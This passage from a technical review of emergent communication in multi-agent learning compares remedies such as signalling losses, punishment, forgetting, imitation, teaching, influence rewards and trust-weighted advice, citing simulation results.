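|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

A digits run counted if its final reward was above 0.2. That is a low threshold, but the runs that passed it averaged between 0.92 and 0.99. For Treasure Hunt the threshold was 13, the best result in 50 runs without communication. Eccles and colleagues also tried an influence reward, which rewarded the sender for changing what the receiver does, but it gave no significant improvement in either task.

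To check this explanation, they calculated at intervals during training on the digits how much each agent could gain by making the best possible use of the channel, given the other's behaviour at that point. With the listening loss, the sender's possible gain rose before the receiver's. With the signalling loss, the receiver's rose first. Each loss therefore first made the problem easier for the other agent, as expected from the product *sr*.

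The treasure protocols were often crude. In the median-scoring run with both losses, the first agent stayed by the rightmost tunnel and reported whether the treasure was there. One of its symbols meant "rightmost tunnel" about 75 per cent of the time, and the partner had to search the other three tunnels unaided. When the experimenters overrode the channel and sent that symbol constantly, the partner reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101, which shows it had learned to listen. The pair used the channel but still pooled three of the four states. Most of the rise in average reward came from getting more runs to communicate at all. Among runs that did, the average rose only from 14.67 without the extra losses to 15.41 with both.

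Villanger and Bojesen (2023), in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, extended the signalling loss to messages made of real numbers. Their version penalises any two messages in a training batch that lie too close together, so that different observations spread out over the available space. In one of their games, a sender guides a receiver towards a hidden sequence of letters, and a perfect pair would score 1. They ran each version 30 times and averaged the best result that each run reached:

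| Messages and training | Reward only | Signalling loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, separate training | 0.693 | 0.551 | 0.782 |
| Continuous, separate training | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.897 |
| Continuous, gradients between agents | 0.780 | 0.958 | 0.921 |

Adding the signalling loss to ordinary reward improved results in every row. With discrete messages, using the loss alone made results worse, which fits the idea that it can get agents to use a channel but can't teach them what is worth saying. Passing gradients between the agents made almost no difference unless the signalling loss was also used. These are peak scores, however, and a system that has to be deployed at a fixed time may do worse.

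### Punishment, spare signals and forgetting

None of this stops urn learners from getting stuck. Barrett tested several remedies in simulation, the simplest of which is punishment. After a failed play, each player removes a ball of the kind it drew, unless it is the last of that kind. The table shows the share of 1,000 runs that ended with a success rate above 0.8 with four states, or above about ⅞ with eight, so a run whose final protocol confuses even one pair of states counts as a failure.

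| Balls added for success, removed for failure | Four states | Eight states |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
| 3, 1 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 2, 1 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1, 1 | 99.2% | 18.5% |

Equal reward and punishment is the best setting for four states but works badly for eight, where about a fifth of runs ended below a success rate of ½. After a first success with eight states, two of the sender's nine balls are for the signal that worked, and two of the receiver's nine are for the act. The next time the sender draws that signal in that state, the pair fails seven times in nine, and a failure cancels the sender's gain. With four states, the pair fails only three times in five. If success adds two balls, one failure removes only half of what the pair has learned. Punishment that is too heavy also causes failures with four states. When each failure removed two balls and each success added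 one, only 76.0 per cent of runs succeeded.

The right amount of punishment therefore depends on the size of the game, which a designer may not know in advance. In *Reinforcement with Iterative Punishment*, Barrett and Gabriel (2021) report a form of punishment that remains highly effective in complex signalling games and can easily be extended to tune itself.

Giving agents more signals than states is simpler still. In batches of 200 runs, Barrett found that one extra signal cut failures in the three-state game from 12 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and two cut them to zero. With four states, the failure rate fell from 18.5 per cent to 3 per cent with one extra signal and 1.5 per cent with two. An extra signal gives a state that shares a signal another chance to get its own. The agents end up with synonyms, which do little harm unless bandwidth is scarce. Spare signals make traps rare but don't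 rule them out, because under the theorem of Hu and colleagues one state can still take all the spare signals while two others share one. Spare signals also don't help agents that never begin to communicate. In the digits task, agents had 20 messages for ten digits, but all 50 runs without an extra loss failed.

Forgetting addresses the other problem, the lasting influence of early luck. One of Barrett's models multiplies every count in every urn by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after each play. All 100 runs then approached perfect success, whether there were three, four or eight states. Occasional random signals had no such effect. The random changes have to grow with the number of balls in the urns, or the accumulated balls soon outweigh them.

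Barrett and Zollman compared three rules for forgetting in a more orderly way. Under the first, old weights fade by a fixed fraction at each play, and agents judge each reward against what they have come to expect. They tested it on the hardest case for plain urns, three states with frequencies of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When weights faded by 0.1 per cent per play, 36.4 per cent of runs still ended below a success rate of 0.93. At 1 per cent none did, and the average success rate was 0.986. Faster fading lowered the success rate to 0.964 at 10 per cent and 0.937 at 30 per cent, because the agents also forgot what they had got right.

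The second rule replaces the running total for each option with an average that favours recent rewards, and picks options with probability proportional to e^(λ × average). With a high λ and a very short memory, all 1,000 runs of the three-state game came close to a perfect protocol within 10,000 plays. With λ at 5, the lowest value tested, no run did, because the agents kept choosing too randomly to settle on a protocol.

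Under the third rule, the agent remembers only its last choice for each state or signal. It keeps a choice that succeeded and replaces one that failed with a random one. Barrett and Zollman prove that this always reaches a signalling system when there are as many signals and acts as states, however often each state occurs. If two states share a signal, some signal must be unused, and the receiver's single response to the shared signal is wrong for at least one of the two states. In that state the sender will fail, and may switch to the unused signal. Once every state has its own signal, the receiver can correct its wrong acts one at a time in the same way. Each step has some chance of happening, so with enough plays the whole sequence eventually occurs. The agents then always succeed, so they stop changing their choices.

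The randomness is essential because a rule that always *switches* after a failure sends two-state learners round in closed loops, and they never reach a signalling system unless they start in one. The guarantee also assumes no errors. A single misheard signal makes a pair that communicates perfectly change a good choice, which causes more failures and more changes. A rule with a longer memory is safer on a noisy channel.

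### Making signals compete for states

Shearer proposes a rule that keeps every ball but arranges the urns differently. The sender has an urn for each signal, filled with balls for states. When it sees state C, it draws from the urn for signal 1 and sends that signal if the ball is for C. Otherwise it tries signal 2, and so on. If no ball matches, it stays silent. The receiver has an urn for each act and goes through them the same way. After a success, each player adds a ball to the urn it used.

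This uses information that ordinary urn learners ignore. Suppose the urn for signal 1 holds eight balls for state B and one each for A and C. The sender then uses signal 1 in state C only one time in ten, because the signal's history with B makes that choice less likely. The difference is clearest when there is only one signal. Ordinary learners use it for every state, whereas Shearer's learners use it for only one and stay silent in the rest, which leaves those states free for a new signal.

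Silence lowers the success rate at first. With three states and one ball of each kind in every urn, the first round succeeds with probability about 0.17, half the rate of blind guessing. In the long run, the rule does much better than ordinary urns. Shearer ran 10,000 simulations, each of ten million plays, of a five-state game in which the states' frequencies ranged from about 1 to 32 per cent. Of these simulations, 99.1 per cent ended with a success rate above 99.9 per cent.

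Shearer claims that the rule always reaches a signalling system, but the printed proof does not show that the learners must settle. It assumes that every draw probability settles at 0 or 1 and shows that the result must then be a signalling system. Shearer works through the details for two states and says that the general case follows in the same way with more terms. The simulations, which went up to seven states, also support the claim.

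### What a guarantee can promise

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove results for a much wider class of games. An informed agent, called the human, sees a state and acts. An assistant sees only that action and responds. They share a reward that may depend on the state and both actions, so the human's action can be useful in itself as well as a signal. Lewis's game is the special case in which the human's action is only a signal.

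They measure success by assistance regret, which is a factor α times the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over *T* rounds, minus the total the agents earned. Learning succeeds if this regret grows more slowly than *T*, because the average shortfall per round then shrinks to zero. Their algorithms achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632.

The factor comes from the difficulty of finding a good protocol. With ten states, ten human actions and ten assistant actions, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. But each further response the assistant learns adds less than it would have added earlier, and known methods use this property to find, in reasonable time, a solution worth at least 63.2 per cent of the best one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless the complexity classes RP and NP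 are equal, which most theorists believe is false.

That limit applies to the worst case. In Lewis's game, a perfect protocol is easy to write down, and the forgetful rule above finds one. The limit also means that the guarantee does not rule out pooling. A pair that confuses two of three states scores ⅔, which is above 0.632, so it would meet the standard forever without learning to tell them apart.

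How fast the agents learn depends on what they share at the outset. If they share nothing, regret grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. Regret grows roughly as √*T* if they agree beforehand on a table that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, because the human can then use its actions to tell the assistant which policy to follow. Halving the average then takes about four times as many rounds, and no algorithm can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors. A designer who builds both agents can easily give them such a table, but the table is already a small language, and whether agents can learn as fast without one is an open question.

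The proof's more practical lesson is that the two sides should learn at different speeds. The human works out a plan for both players from past states, follows its own part, and changes the plan rarely. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action and adapts quickly after each change. Total regret is then at most the regret of the plan plus the regret the assistant adds while adapting to changes in it. Urn learners, by contrast, both start out flexible and become less flexible together. The assistant needs to know only its list of actions and the rewards it receives, but the human must know what reward every combination of actions would give in each state, which is far more than a typical independent learner knows.

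### Changing the optimiser

*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) gives reason to expect little benefit from switching to a more modern learning algorithm when agents have settled on a poor way of using the channel. The study compared four first-order methods, which shift each agent's policy step by step in the direction that currently improves its payoff. One of the four was PPO, a popular method for training neural agents. The games were small, with two states, two signals and two acts, and in some of them the players' interests differed.

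Its main theorem concerns strict equilibria, in which every player has exactly one best choice in every situation. When every signal is in use, an equilibrium is stable in the sense that nearby learners converge to it if and only if it is strict. The theorem applies to learners that use standard methods and start close enough to the equilibrium. Lewis's signalling systems are strict. The three-state trap isn't, because the shared signal has no single best response, but Barrett's urn learners still get stuck in it.

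Sahitaj and colleagues started each method from 50 different points. In five of the seven families of games, all four methods reached an equilibrium in practically every run. But in games with several equilibria in which nobody randomises, a run counted as a success if it reached any of them, including one where the signals carry no information. Which equilibrium a run reached depended on its starting point, not on the method. A high convergence rate in such a study is therefore not evidence that the agents learned to communicate.

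### An order for trying the repairs

These repairs were tried on different kinds of learner, and none of the experiments compares them all on one task. They are ordered below by how demanding each one is and which failure it addresses.

1. Measure the agents' reward with the channel switched off, and record which signals the sender uses in each state. If the channel adds nothing to the reward, the agents probably face the joint exploration problem. If it adds something but two states share a signal, they are more likely to be in a trap.
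2. Provide a few more signals than there are states. This is usually a one-line change, and in Barrett's simulations a single extra signal removed more than four fifths of the failures.
3. If the channel is unused, reduce any entropy bonus on the messages and add the positive-signalling loss, which did better alone than the listening loss in both of the tasks that Eccles and colleagues set. Add the listening loss if some runs still fail.
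4. If that isn't enough and one designer controls all the agents during training, pass gradients between them, and keep the signalling loss.
5. If states share a signal, add mild forgetting, or punish failure by at most half the reward for success. Use less of either as the number of states grows, and check rare states separately.
6. Let the receiver learn faster than the sender. The support for this is a theorem about purpose-built algorithms, so it is more of a gamble with neural networks.
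7. Restart from different initial policies before changing the optimiser, and keep the run with the best success rate in every state. With a failure rate of one in five, three independent runs would all fail less than one time in a hundred.

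## Choosing what agents learn from each other

If a robot copies a better way of climbing stairs, it climbs better whatever the other robots do. The value of a signal, however, depends on who else uses it and what they use it for. An agent that copies a successful peer's perfect code can overwrite a code of its own that already worked perfectly. Designers who want agents to learn from each other therefore have to choose what the agents copy as well as whom they copy.

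### How copying a perfect code can hurt

Two pairs of agents can learn opposite signalling systems and both succeed every time. If the first pair's receiver then copies the second pair's receiver, it will perform act B after signal 1 and act A after signal 2. The first pair's sender has not changed, so that pair's success rate drops from 1 to 0.

If the receiver follows the copied rule with probability *w* and its old rule otherwise, the pair succeeds with probability 1 − *w*, so the damage is proportional to the amount of copying. With *w* at ½, the pair would do equally well with no channel. The receiver can't foresee this from the other receiver's record, which shows the full reward in every round. The copying would do no harm if the sender switched codes at the same moment, but agents that learn separately have no way to arrange this.

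In a larger group, suppose everyone both sends and receives, and partners meet at random. If a share *x* of the group uses the first code and the rest use the second, users of the first code succeed with probability *x* and users of the second with probability 1 − *x*. With 60 per cent on the first code, its users succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, although neither code is better in itself. An agent in the minority would gain by copying the majority.

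That advice can fail when agents choose their partners. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) describes simulated agents on a network whose connections change. Some groups settled on one code, while others became stable hybrids of two complementary strategies. For example, one type of agent might send in the first code and interpret in the second, while the other type does the reverse. Each type then communicates perfectly with the other type but not at all with its own. An agent in such a group that copied a partner's whole policy would become the same type as that partner, and the two could no longer understand each other.

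### Learning by watching others use signals

In the least intrusive form of social learning, an agent watches which signal a peer uses in each state. Spike and colleagues rebuilt earlier models in one framework to compare this with learning from success and learning from feedback. Each agent keeps a memory of state–signal pairs and draws from it at random, much as urn learners draw balls. It uses the same memory to send and interpret signals, so what it learns as a receiver also changes how it sends.

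The versions differ in what agents see. Under reinforcement, the sender and receiver both store the pair they used, but only after a success. Under feedback, the receiver guesses which state the sender meant by pointing to it, and the sender either indicates whether the guess is right or points to the correct state. Under observation, the receiver sees the state and the signal together and stores the pair, whether or not anyone earns a reward.

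Each simulated group had ten agents, five states and five signals, and Spike and colleagues ran most versions 10,000 times. They asked which versions reached a perfect protocol in every run:

| What agents store | What else happens | Perfect in every run? |
|---|---|---|
| Successful pairs | Nothing | No |
| Successful pairs | Memory holds only 35 pairs | Yes |
| Successful pairs | After a failure, both agents delete a copy of the pair they used | No, but in most runs |
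| Successful pairs | After a failure, only the receiver does so | Yes |
| Successful pairs | New agents gradually replace old ones | Yes |
| Observed pairs | Nothing | No |
| Observed pairs | Agents delete a rival pair with the same state | No |
| Observed pairs | Agents delete a rival pair with the same signal | Yes |

The first row shows that no group reached perfect success, but none could have. Every agent started with one copy of each possible pair and never lost any, so there was always a small chance of error. Few groups passed even when the mark was 0.95, which is more telling.

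The last three rows matter most for social learning. Watching others makes a group agree on a code but doesn't make the code better. If everyone uses signal 3 for both B and C, a careful observer learns to do the same. Agents can break this pattern by deleting rival meanings of a signal. When an agent sees signal 3 used for B, it stores that pair and deletes one memory of signal 3 used for C, so the signal drifts towards a single meaning. Deleting rival signals for the same state only removes synonyms, so it doesn't fix the ambiguity.

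Spike and colleagues conclude that reliable signalling has three requirements. Agents need referential information, which links a signal to the state it is about. They need a bias against ambiguity, which favours signals with one meaning over signals with several. They also need to lose some information, because a group's early attempts at signalling contradict each other and would otherwise influence the group forever.

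Another of their models shows that these requirements are separate. Its senders choose the signal that they themselves would be most likely to interpret correctly, which builds in a bias against ambiguity. In a group with fixed membership, such agents still did not reliably reach a perfect protocol until Spike and colleagues limited their memory to 35 pairs. Letting learners that never forget observe each other may therefore give a group a shared code that is not a good one.

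The groups were small, but a few longer tests suggest how the method would scale. Doubling the number of agents, up to 1,280, roughly doubled the total number of interactions needed, so the number per agent stayed about the same. Doubling the number of states and signals quadrupled the total. On a grid where agents met only their neighbours, most runs ended with several local codes instead of one shared code.

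### Imitation among neural networks

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of observation with neural networks. A speaker sees a few colours or images and sends one of 100 symbols to pick out one of them. The listener guesses which one, and after a wrong guess it learns the right answer. It then adjusts its network to interpret the symbol correctly. It also imitates the speaker by making itself more likely to use the same symbol if it were speaking.

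They trained groups of ten agents for two million interactions, with ten runs per version. In one version the agents swapped roles but did not imitate. In another, half the agents always spoke and the other half always listened. The table gives the success rate first, then the probability that two speakers would use the same symbol for the same scene:

| Scenes | Swapping roles, with imitation | Swapping roles, no imitation | Fixed roles |
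|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 99.1%, 93.2% | 99.5%, 76.5% | 97.4%, 5.8% |
| Two objects in a photograph | 99.6%, 94.1% | 99.1%, 53.8% | 97.9%, 1.6% |
| Ten faces | 97.4%, 82.7% | 98.6%, 68.4% | 88.5%, 13.8% |
| Ten everyday scenes | 96.5%, 81.9% | 97.9%, 66.5% | 82.6%, 10.1% |

Imitation made the codes more uniform in all four tasks but slightly lowered success in three of them. These results support using imitation to get agents to agree on a code. Success was already close to its ceiling without imitation, so the results provide little evidence about whether imitation can help failing agents communicate successfully.

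Swapping roles had a larger effect on agreement. In the group with fixed roles, each speaker could keep its own symbols as long as the listeners learned them all, and on two of the tasks the agents succeeded nearly 98 per cent of the time this way. Such a group would score well on an ordinary test of success while having hardly any common language. Adding imitation to the fixed-role agents on the faces task raised agreement only from 13.8 to 18.9 per cent, because a listener that never speaks cannot use what it learns about speaking.

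Kim found that group structure had a similar effect when agents communicated with sketches. Groups with one sender and many receivers, or many senders and one receiver, improved much less at understanding strangers than groups where every agent communicated with every other. A designer who wants a shared code should therefore let agents both send and receive, and vary their partners, before adding an imitation rule.

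Changing partners frequently also helped in its own right. Toquebiau and colleagues found that agents did worse when they stayed with the same partner for many rounds, or saved up many rounds before learning from them. Groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents all reached 91 to 92 per cent agreement on the photograph task after the same number of interactions per agent, although success fell from 99.0 to 95.9 per cent as group size increased.

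### Copying the successful

An agent that can see its peers' rewards could copy whoever earns most. Biologists and economists study a large population of this kind with the replicator equation, which Skyrms notes can describe either reproduction or the imitation of successful strategies. If *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, then

rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × (average reward of strategy *i* − average reward of the population)

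A strategy spreads if it earns more than average, and it spreads faster when there are more users to copy. For the group split between two opposite codes, the equation becomes *x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1). This is positive when *x* is above ½ and negative when below, so the more common code takes over. In a version with separate generations, where each code's share grows in proportion to its reward, a 60 per cent majority grows to 69, 84, 96 and then 99.8 per cent over four generations. Copying successful agents can therefore settle a conflict between good codes quickly, provided the whole population mixes and rewards reflect meetings with everyone.

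Imitation is less reliable when the population confuses some states. In *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (2009), Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues started the three-state game from random mixtures of strategies, with separate populations of senders and receivers. About 4.7 per cent of the starting points led to partial pooling, with a success rate of ⅔. Barrett's urn learners failed in 9.6 per cent of runs, but they all began with identical urns, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation is safer.

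A population of agents that copy more successful peers can fall into the same trap as urn learners. All senders use signal 3 for both states B and C, while some use signal 1 for state A and others use signal 2. After signal 3, some receivers choose act B and others choose act C. Everyone earns ⅔ on average, so no agent has a more successful peer to copy.

A few senders who switch to a perfect code earn only ½ with the existing receivers, so their peers have no reason to copy them. They would earn more with receivers who already used the new code, but such receivers are just as rare.

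The variety in the population makes the bad protocol harder to replace. If all senders used signal 1 for A and all receivers answered signal 3 with act B, signal 2 would be free to stand for C. Senders and receivers who used it that way would earn ⅔ with the existing population and 1 with each other, so the perfect code could spread.

Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, worked out which protocols can resist rare alternatives in this way. Such a protocol may use one signal for several states or several signals for one state. But a protocol cannot last if two signals each stand for the same two states, or if a signal is unused while receivers never infer some state. Urn learners get stuck in much the same patterns. This is less surprising given that, as Skyrms points out, the replicator equation also describes a limiting case of reinforcement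 learning.

Imperfect copying can help agents escape useless protocols. Huttegger and colleagues added random changes of strategy, at a rate of 1 per cent, to the two-state game with equally common states. The useless protocols collapsed into a single unstable point, while at each signalling system about 98.7 per cent of senders and receivers kept the right strategy. But Skyrms reports that when one state is much more common than the other, a little random change may not dislodge a protocol that ignores the signal. Agents that copy their most successful peers could therefore still lose their signal for a rare danger.

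Copying success also requires agents to see each other's rewards and enough of a peer's behaviour to reproduce its whole policy, including what it does in rare states.

### When everyone copies

Copying can only spread discoveries that agents have already made. Jost and Li (2013), in *Group level effects of social versus individual learning*, studied the balance between copying and individual learning in a bargaining game, where a buyer and a seller each name a price between 0 and 50. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the seller gains its own price and the buyer gains 50 minus its own price. Otherwise, neither gains anything. One population contained only individual learners, while the other started with half individual learners and half imitators.

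When the imitators copied their best-paid neighbour, the mixed population of sellers pushed the price to about 27; an even split would have been 25. The share of imitators rose from 50 to 88 per cent in 60 generations, fell to 43 per cent by generation 100, recovered, fell to 22 per cent by generation 140, and reached 100 per cent by about generation 170. Jost and Li argue that the imitators' takeover did no harm because the price had already settled. They add that most sellers were still individual learners when it settled, but they put that at about generation 80 and the first dip in imitators, to 43 per cent, at generation 100.

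Jost and Li also ran a tournament between ten copying rules. Copying the neighbour with the highest payoff came first, followed by copying the player with the highest payoff among several chosen at random. Copying someone whose payoff or number of successes was above average came last. But sellers gained what buyers lost in this game, so the results don't show that copying would help two sides with a common interest. In a signalling game, the peer with the highest payoff may also belong to a group that uses the opposite code.

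People face the same trade-off. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw a growing stock of public data and each other's opinions. Imitating each other improved their performance, even though ideal reasoners would not have needed to. The experimenters warn that a group would do very badly if everyone ignored the data and copied everyone else.

The simplest precaution for designers is to exempt some agents, or some share of every agent's choices, from copying so that they can explore. Senders and receivers also have to explore together. In the three-state trap, a lone sender with a better code earns less reward than its peers, so a group that explores one agent at a time may keep rejecting that code. A better trial would give a sender and a receiver the same new code and let them practise together for a while before comparing their rewards with everyone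 else's.

### Teaching and advice

A teacher can give a learner information that the learner would not come across by watching. In peer advising, one agent recommends an action to another. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei et al., 2019), agents learn when to ask a teammate for advice, when to give it and what to recommend. The adviser has to know enough about the learner's situation to recommend a useful action.

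Whether advice about signals is good also depends on the learner's partners. "Clean the river now" can be good advice whoever gives it, but "use signal 1 for state A" is good only if the partners take signal 1 to mean state A. A teacher from the pair with the opposite code would always give the wrong advice, even though it was sincere and experienced. Before adopting such advice, a learner could try the recommended signal with its own partner for a few rounds, but this test will reject even a better code if the partner hasn't learned it yet.

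*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) compares tribes of simulated creatures under different social structures, only some of which allowed creatures to command each other. Tribes with no authority did worst because no teaching took place. The creatures had their signals from the start, so this is evidence that teaching spreads useful behaviour, but only indirect evidence about inventing a code.

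The same work describes an earlier robot simulation that is more relevant to codes. In one arrangement, each robot heard signals only from its own parent, and in the other, it heard every member of the previous generation. Communication counted as successful if at least half of the final generation used two signals to tell two objects apart. This happened only when robots heard just their parents, possibly because a newcomer with many teachers hears conflicting codes before the group has agreed on one. The agents of Toquebiau and colleagues also had many partners, but they kept adjusting to each other, so early conflicts had time to disappear. More teachers may therefore help only when the teachers already agree or are still learning too.

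### Replacing the learners

In iterated learning, a new agent learns from an older one and then teaches the next. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) explains that in the original version each learner sees only part of its teacher's language. Many later versions alternate between having an agent practise a task and having a new agent learn the language it used.

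Replacing agents solved the problem for the reinforcement learners of Spike and colleagues because it removed old habits, including mistakes from the group's first rounds. Each newcomer had 35 interactions with the existing group and then replaced the oldest member.

Turnover also amplifies whatever the learners find easy. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on words for quantities. They ran 300 generations of ten small neural networks, starting from random meanings. Individual networks had a slight bias towards monotone meanings, which stay true as the number grows, as "at least three" does but "an even number" does not. Small learning errors tended to favour monotone meanings, so over the generations monotonicity became a strong feature of the language.

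A designer can use this effect if learners prefer unambiguous signals, but if they tend to merge rare states, turnover could make the merger permanent. Newcomers may also see too few examples to learn the signal for a rare state. If a newcomer sees 35 examples and danger comes up once in a hundred rounds, the chance that it never sees the danger signal is 0.99³⁵, or about 70 per cent. Training newcomers on a balanced set of states would avoid this, but it would require some control over what the teachers demonstrate.

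Imitation within a group also makes its code quicker for newcomers to learn. Toquebiau and colleagues trained groups of 100 agents to 95 per cent success with different amounts of imitation, then added a newcomer who only listened. When the group had not used imitation, the newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions on average to reach the same level. With the strongest imitation, it needed fewer than 5,000, because it had fewer symbols to learn and heard them used more consistently.

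In a test reported in *GlossoGen* (2026), teams of language-model agents developed codes over 14 rounds, and then a newcomer replaced a member. Some of the codes that had worked well for the original team passed successfully to the newcomer, but others did not. A team that expects to replace its members should therefore test a code on a newcomer before relying on it.

### Rewarding influence

Instead of copying anything, an agent can earn an extra reward for changing what others do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this influence reward as a way to encourage both coordination and communication. An agent's total reward is

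α × reward from the task + β × influence

where α and β set the balance. To measure influence, the agent asks how another agent would have acted if it had sent a different message. It works out the other agent's probabilities for each alternative message and averages them, weighting each message by how likely it was. The influence of the actual message on one listener is then

Σ P(act, given the message sent) × ln [P(act, given the message sent) / P(act, averaged over messages)]

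with the sum running over the listener's possible acts. The sender adds this up over all listeners.

Suppose both signals are equally common, and a receiver performs act A nine times in ten after signal 1 and once in ten after signal 2. Averaged over messages, it performs each act half the time. The influence of signal 1 is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The influence would be 0 if the receiver ignored the signals and 0.69 if it responded to them with perfect consistency. Like the positive-listening loss, the formula gives the same value if the receiver consistently does the wrong thing.

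Jaques and colleagues answer this last problem by pointing out that their receivers choose acts only to increase their own reward from the task, so a receiver should learn to respond to messages only if they help it. An influential sender would then have to send something useful. This argument applies to receivers that have already learned what to ignore, and a receiver early in training may still respond to noise. The argument also assumes that the same agents meet repeatedly, so that a sender who misleads others loses its influence. Even a message that helps its receiver may not benefit the whole group.

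They tested the idea in two games with five agents, who earned a point for each apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking ruins the supply. The table gives the group's final reward, based on five random seeds at the best settings found for each method:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
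|---|---|---|
| Standard learners | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the standard learners in both games, but each beat the earlier method in only one game. The advantage over standard learners also held across the five best settings, so it did not depend on one lucky choice of settings. Jaques and colleagues left out Harvest runs where one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer picker raised the group's total. Excluding these runs was reasonable, but it leaves unclear how often agents failed this way.

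Some agents learned to signal without a message channel. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going to an apple. Agents that couldn't see the apples learned to read its movements. When agents had a message channel, influence was above its average in less than 10 per cent of time steps, which suggests that receivers acted on the messages only occasionally.

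Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument that influential messages are useful, but it doesn't prove that the messages caused the higher rewards. Settings that help agents learn the game in general could increase both influence and reward.

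The method also needs a good estimate of how others would have reacted. Jaques and colleagues first gave agents access to each other's policies during training. In the last version in the table, each agent instead learned to predict the others from their visible actions, which makes independent training possible. That version rewarded influence through actions, so it doesn't show that independent agents could learn to use a message channel this way. Since an influence reward gave Eccles and colleagues no significant improvement, the simpler losses are worth trying first when a channel goes unused.

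### Comparing the options

A builder can combine these methods, choosing them based on the problem to fix and what the agents can observe. Agents that copy or teach each other also need a rule for choosing peers, such as a trust score.

| Method | What agents must see | What it can improve | What it can leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing signal use | A peer's signal and the state it refers to | Agreement within a group, and ease of learning for newcomers | States that share a signal, unless agents also have a bias against ambiguity |
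| Copying successful agents | Peers' rewards and most of their policies | Spread of the more successful code in a mixed population | Partial pooling, opposite codes in separate groups, and lack of exploration |
| Teaching or advice | Recommendations, and enough context to apply them | Speed of learning, and knowledge of rare situations | Sincere advice in a code that the learner's partners don't use |
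| Replacing learners | A sample of the existing group's signals | Old habits and early mistakes | Loss of rare signals, and unhelpful biases that grow over generations |
| Influence reward | Other agents' policies, or enough of their actions to predict them | Unused channels, in some tasks | Whether the influence benefits the group, and whether strangers share the code |

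## Weighting teachers by trust

A learner with several teachers can't know in advance which of them to follow. *Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The learner has to try advice from peers who may turn out to be poor teachers. The peers are still learning too, so recent results should count for more than old ones.

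Learners who accept advice from everyone can lose all the benefit of advice. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied agents who choose from the same options and recommend their favourites to each other. If 20 honest agents share 100 options, each has to explore only about five and can hear about the rest from the others. But if agents use methods that accept every recommendation, a single agent recommending bad options is enough to make their performance guarantee no better than that of an agent working alone.

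A trust score records what a learner has found out about each teacher. Weinberg's proposal, TSLEC, combines such a score with explicit teaching and communication through invented symbols.

### How TSLEC works

Four agents divide four books, three hats, two balls, three pens and two keys. Each agent privately values each kind of item at between 1 and 6, and its reward is the total value of the items it gets. An episode is one negotiation of three rounds, and a run lasts 100 episodes. Every 25 episodes, a kind of item becomes more valuable, or its quantity halves or doubles.

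Each round goes as follows:

1. Every agent takes an aggressive, cooperative or balanced stance. If it trusts any peer above 0.7, it usually takes the stance it has learned from the peer it trusts most. Otherwise it relies on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of the reward that each action will bring in each situation and corrects the estimate as rewards come in. Now and then it picks a stance at random.
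2. It turns the stance and its private values into a proposal, which is a list of demands, offers and requests for particular items.
3. It translates the proposal into symbols and broadcasts them. If it has no symbol for a concept, it makes one from an @ sign, its own number and a running count, so agent 2's first three symbols are @20, @21 and @22.
4. The other agents decode the proposals, and the items go to the proposal with the highest rating. All agents then correct their Q-learning estimates.

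Agents teach after the third round. Any agent whose reward beat its own average over the last ten episodes broadcasts its two most successful strategies. Each learner compares the teacher's reward in this episode with its own average over the last five. If the teacher's reward was higher, the learner adds 0.1 to its trust in that teacher; otherwise it subtracts 0.05. Trust starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. The learner adopts the strategies only if its updated trust is above 0.7 and the teacher did better than the learner.

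### The trust rule by hand

An agent counts as a trusted teacher once its trust score is above 0.7. Two good episodes raise an unfamiliar agent's score from 0.5 to only 0.7, so it needs a third, which raises the score to 0.8.

If a teacher beats the learner's average with probability *p*, the expected change in its score is

0.1*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.15*p* − 0.05

This is positive whenever *p* is above ⅓. A teacher who falls below the learner's average in three out of five episodes still gains 0.01 per episode.

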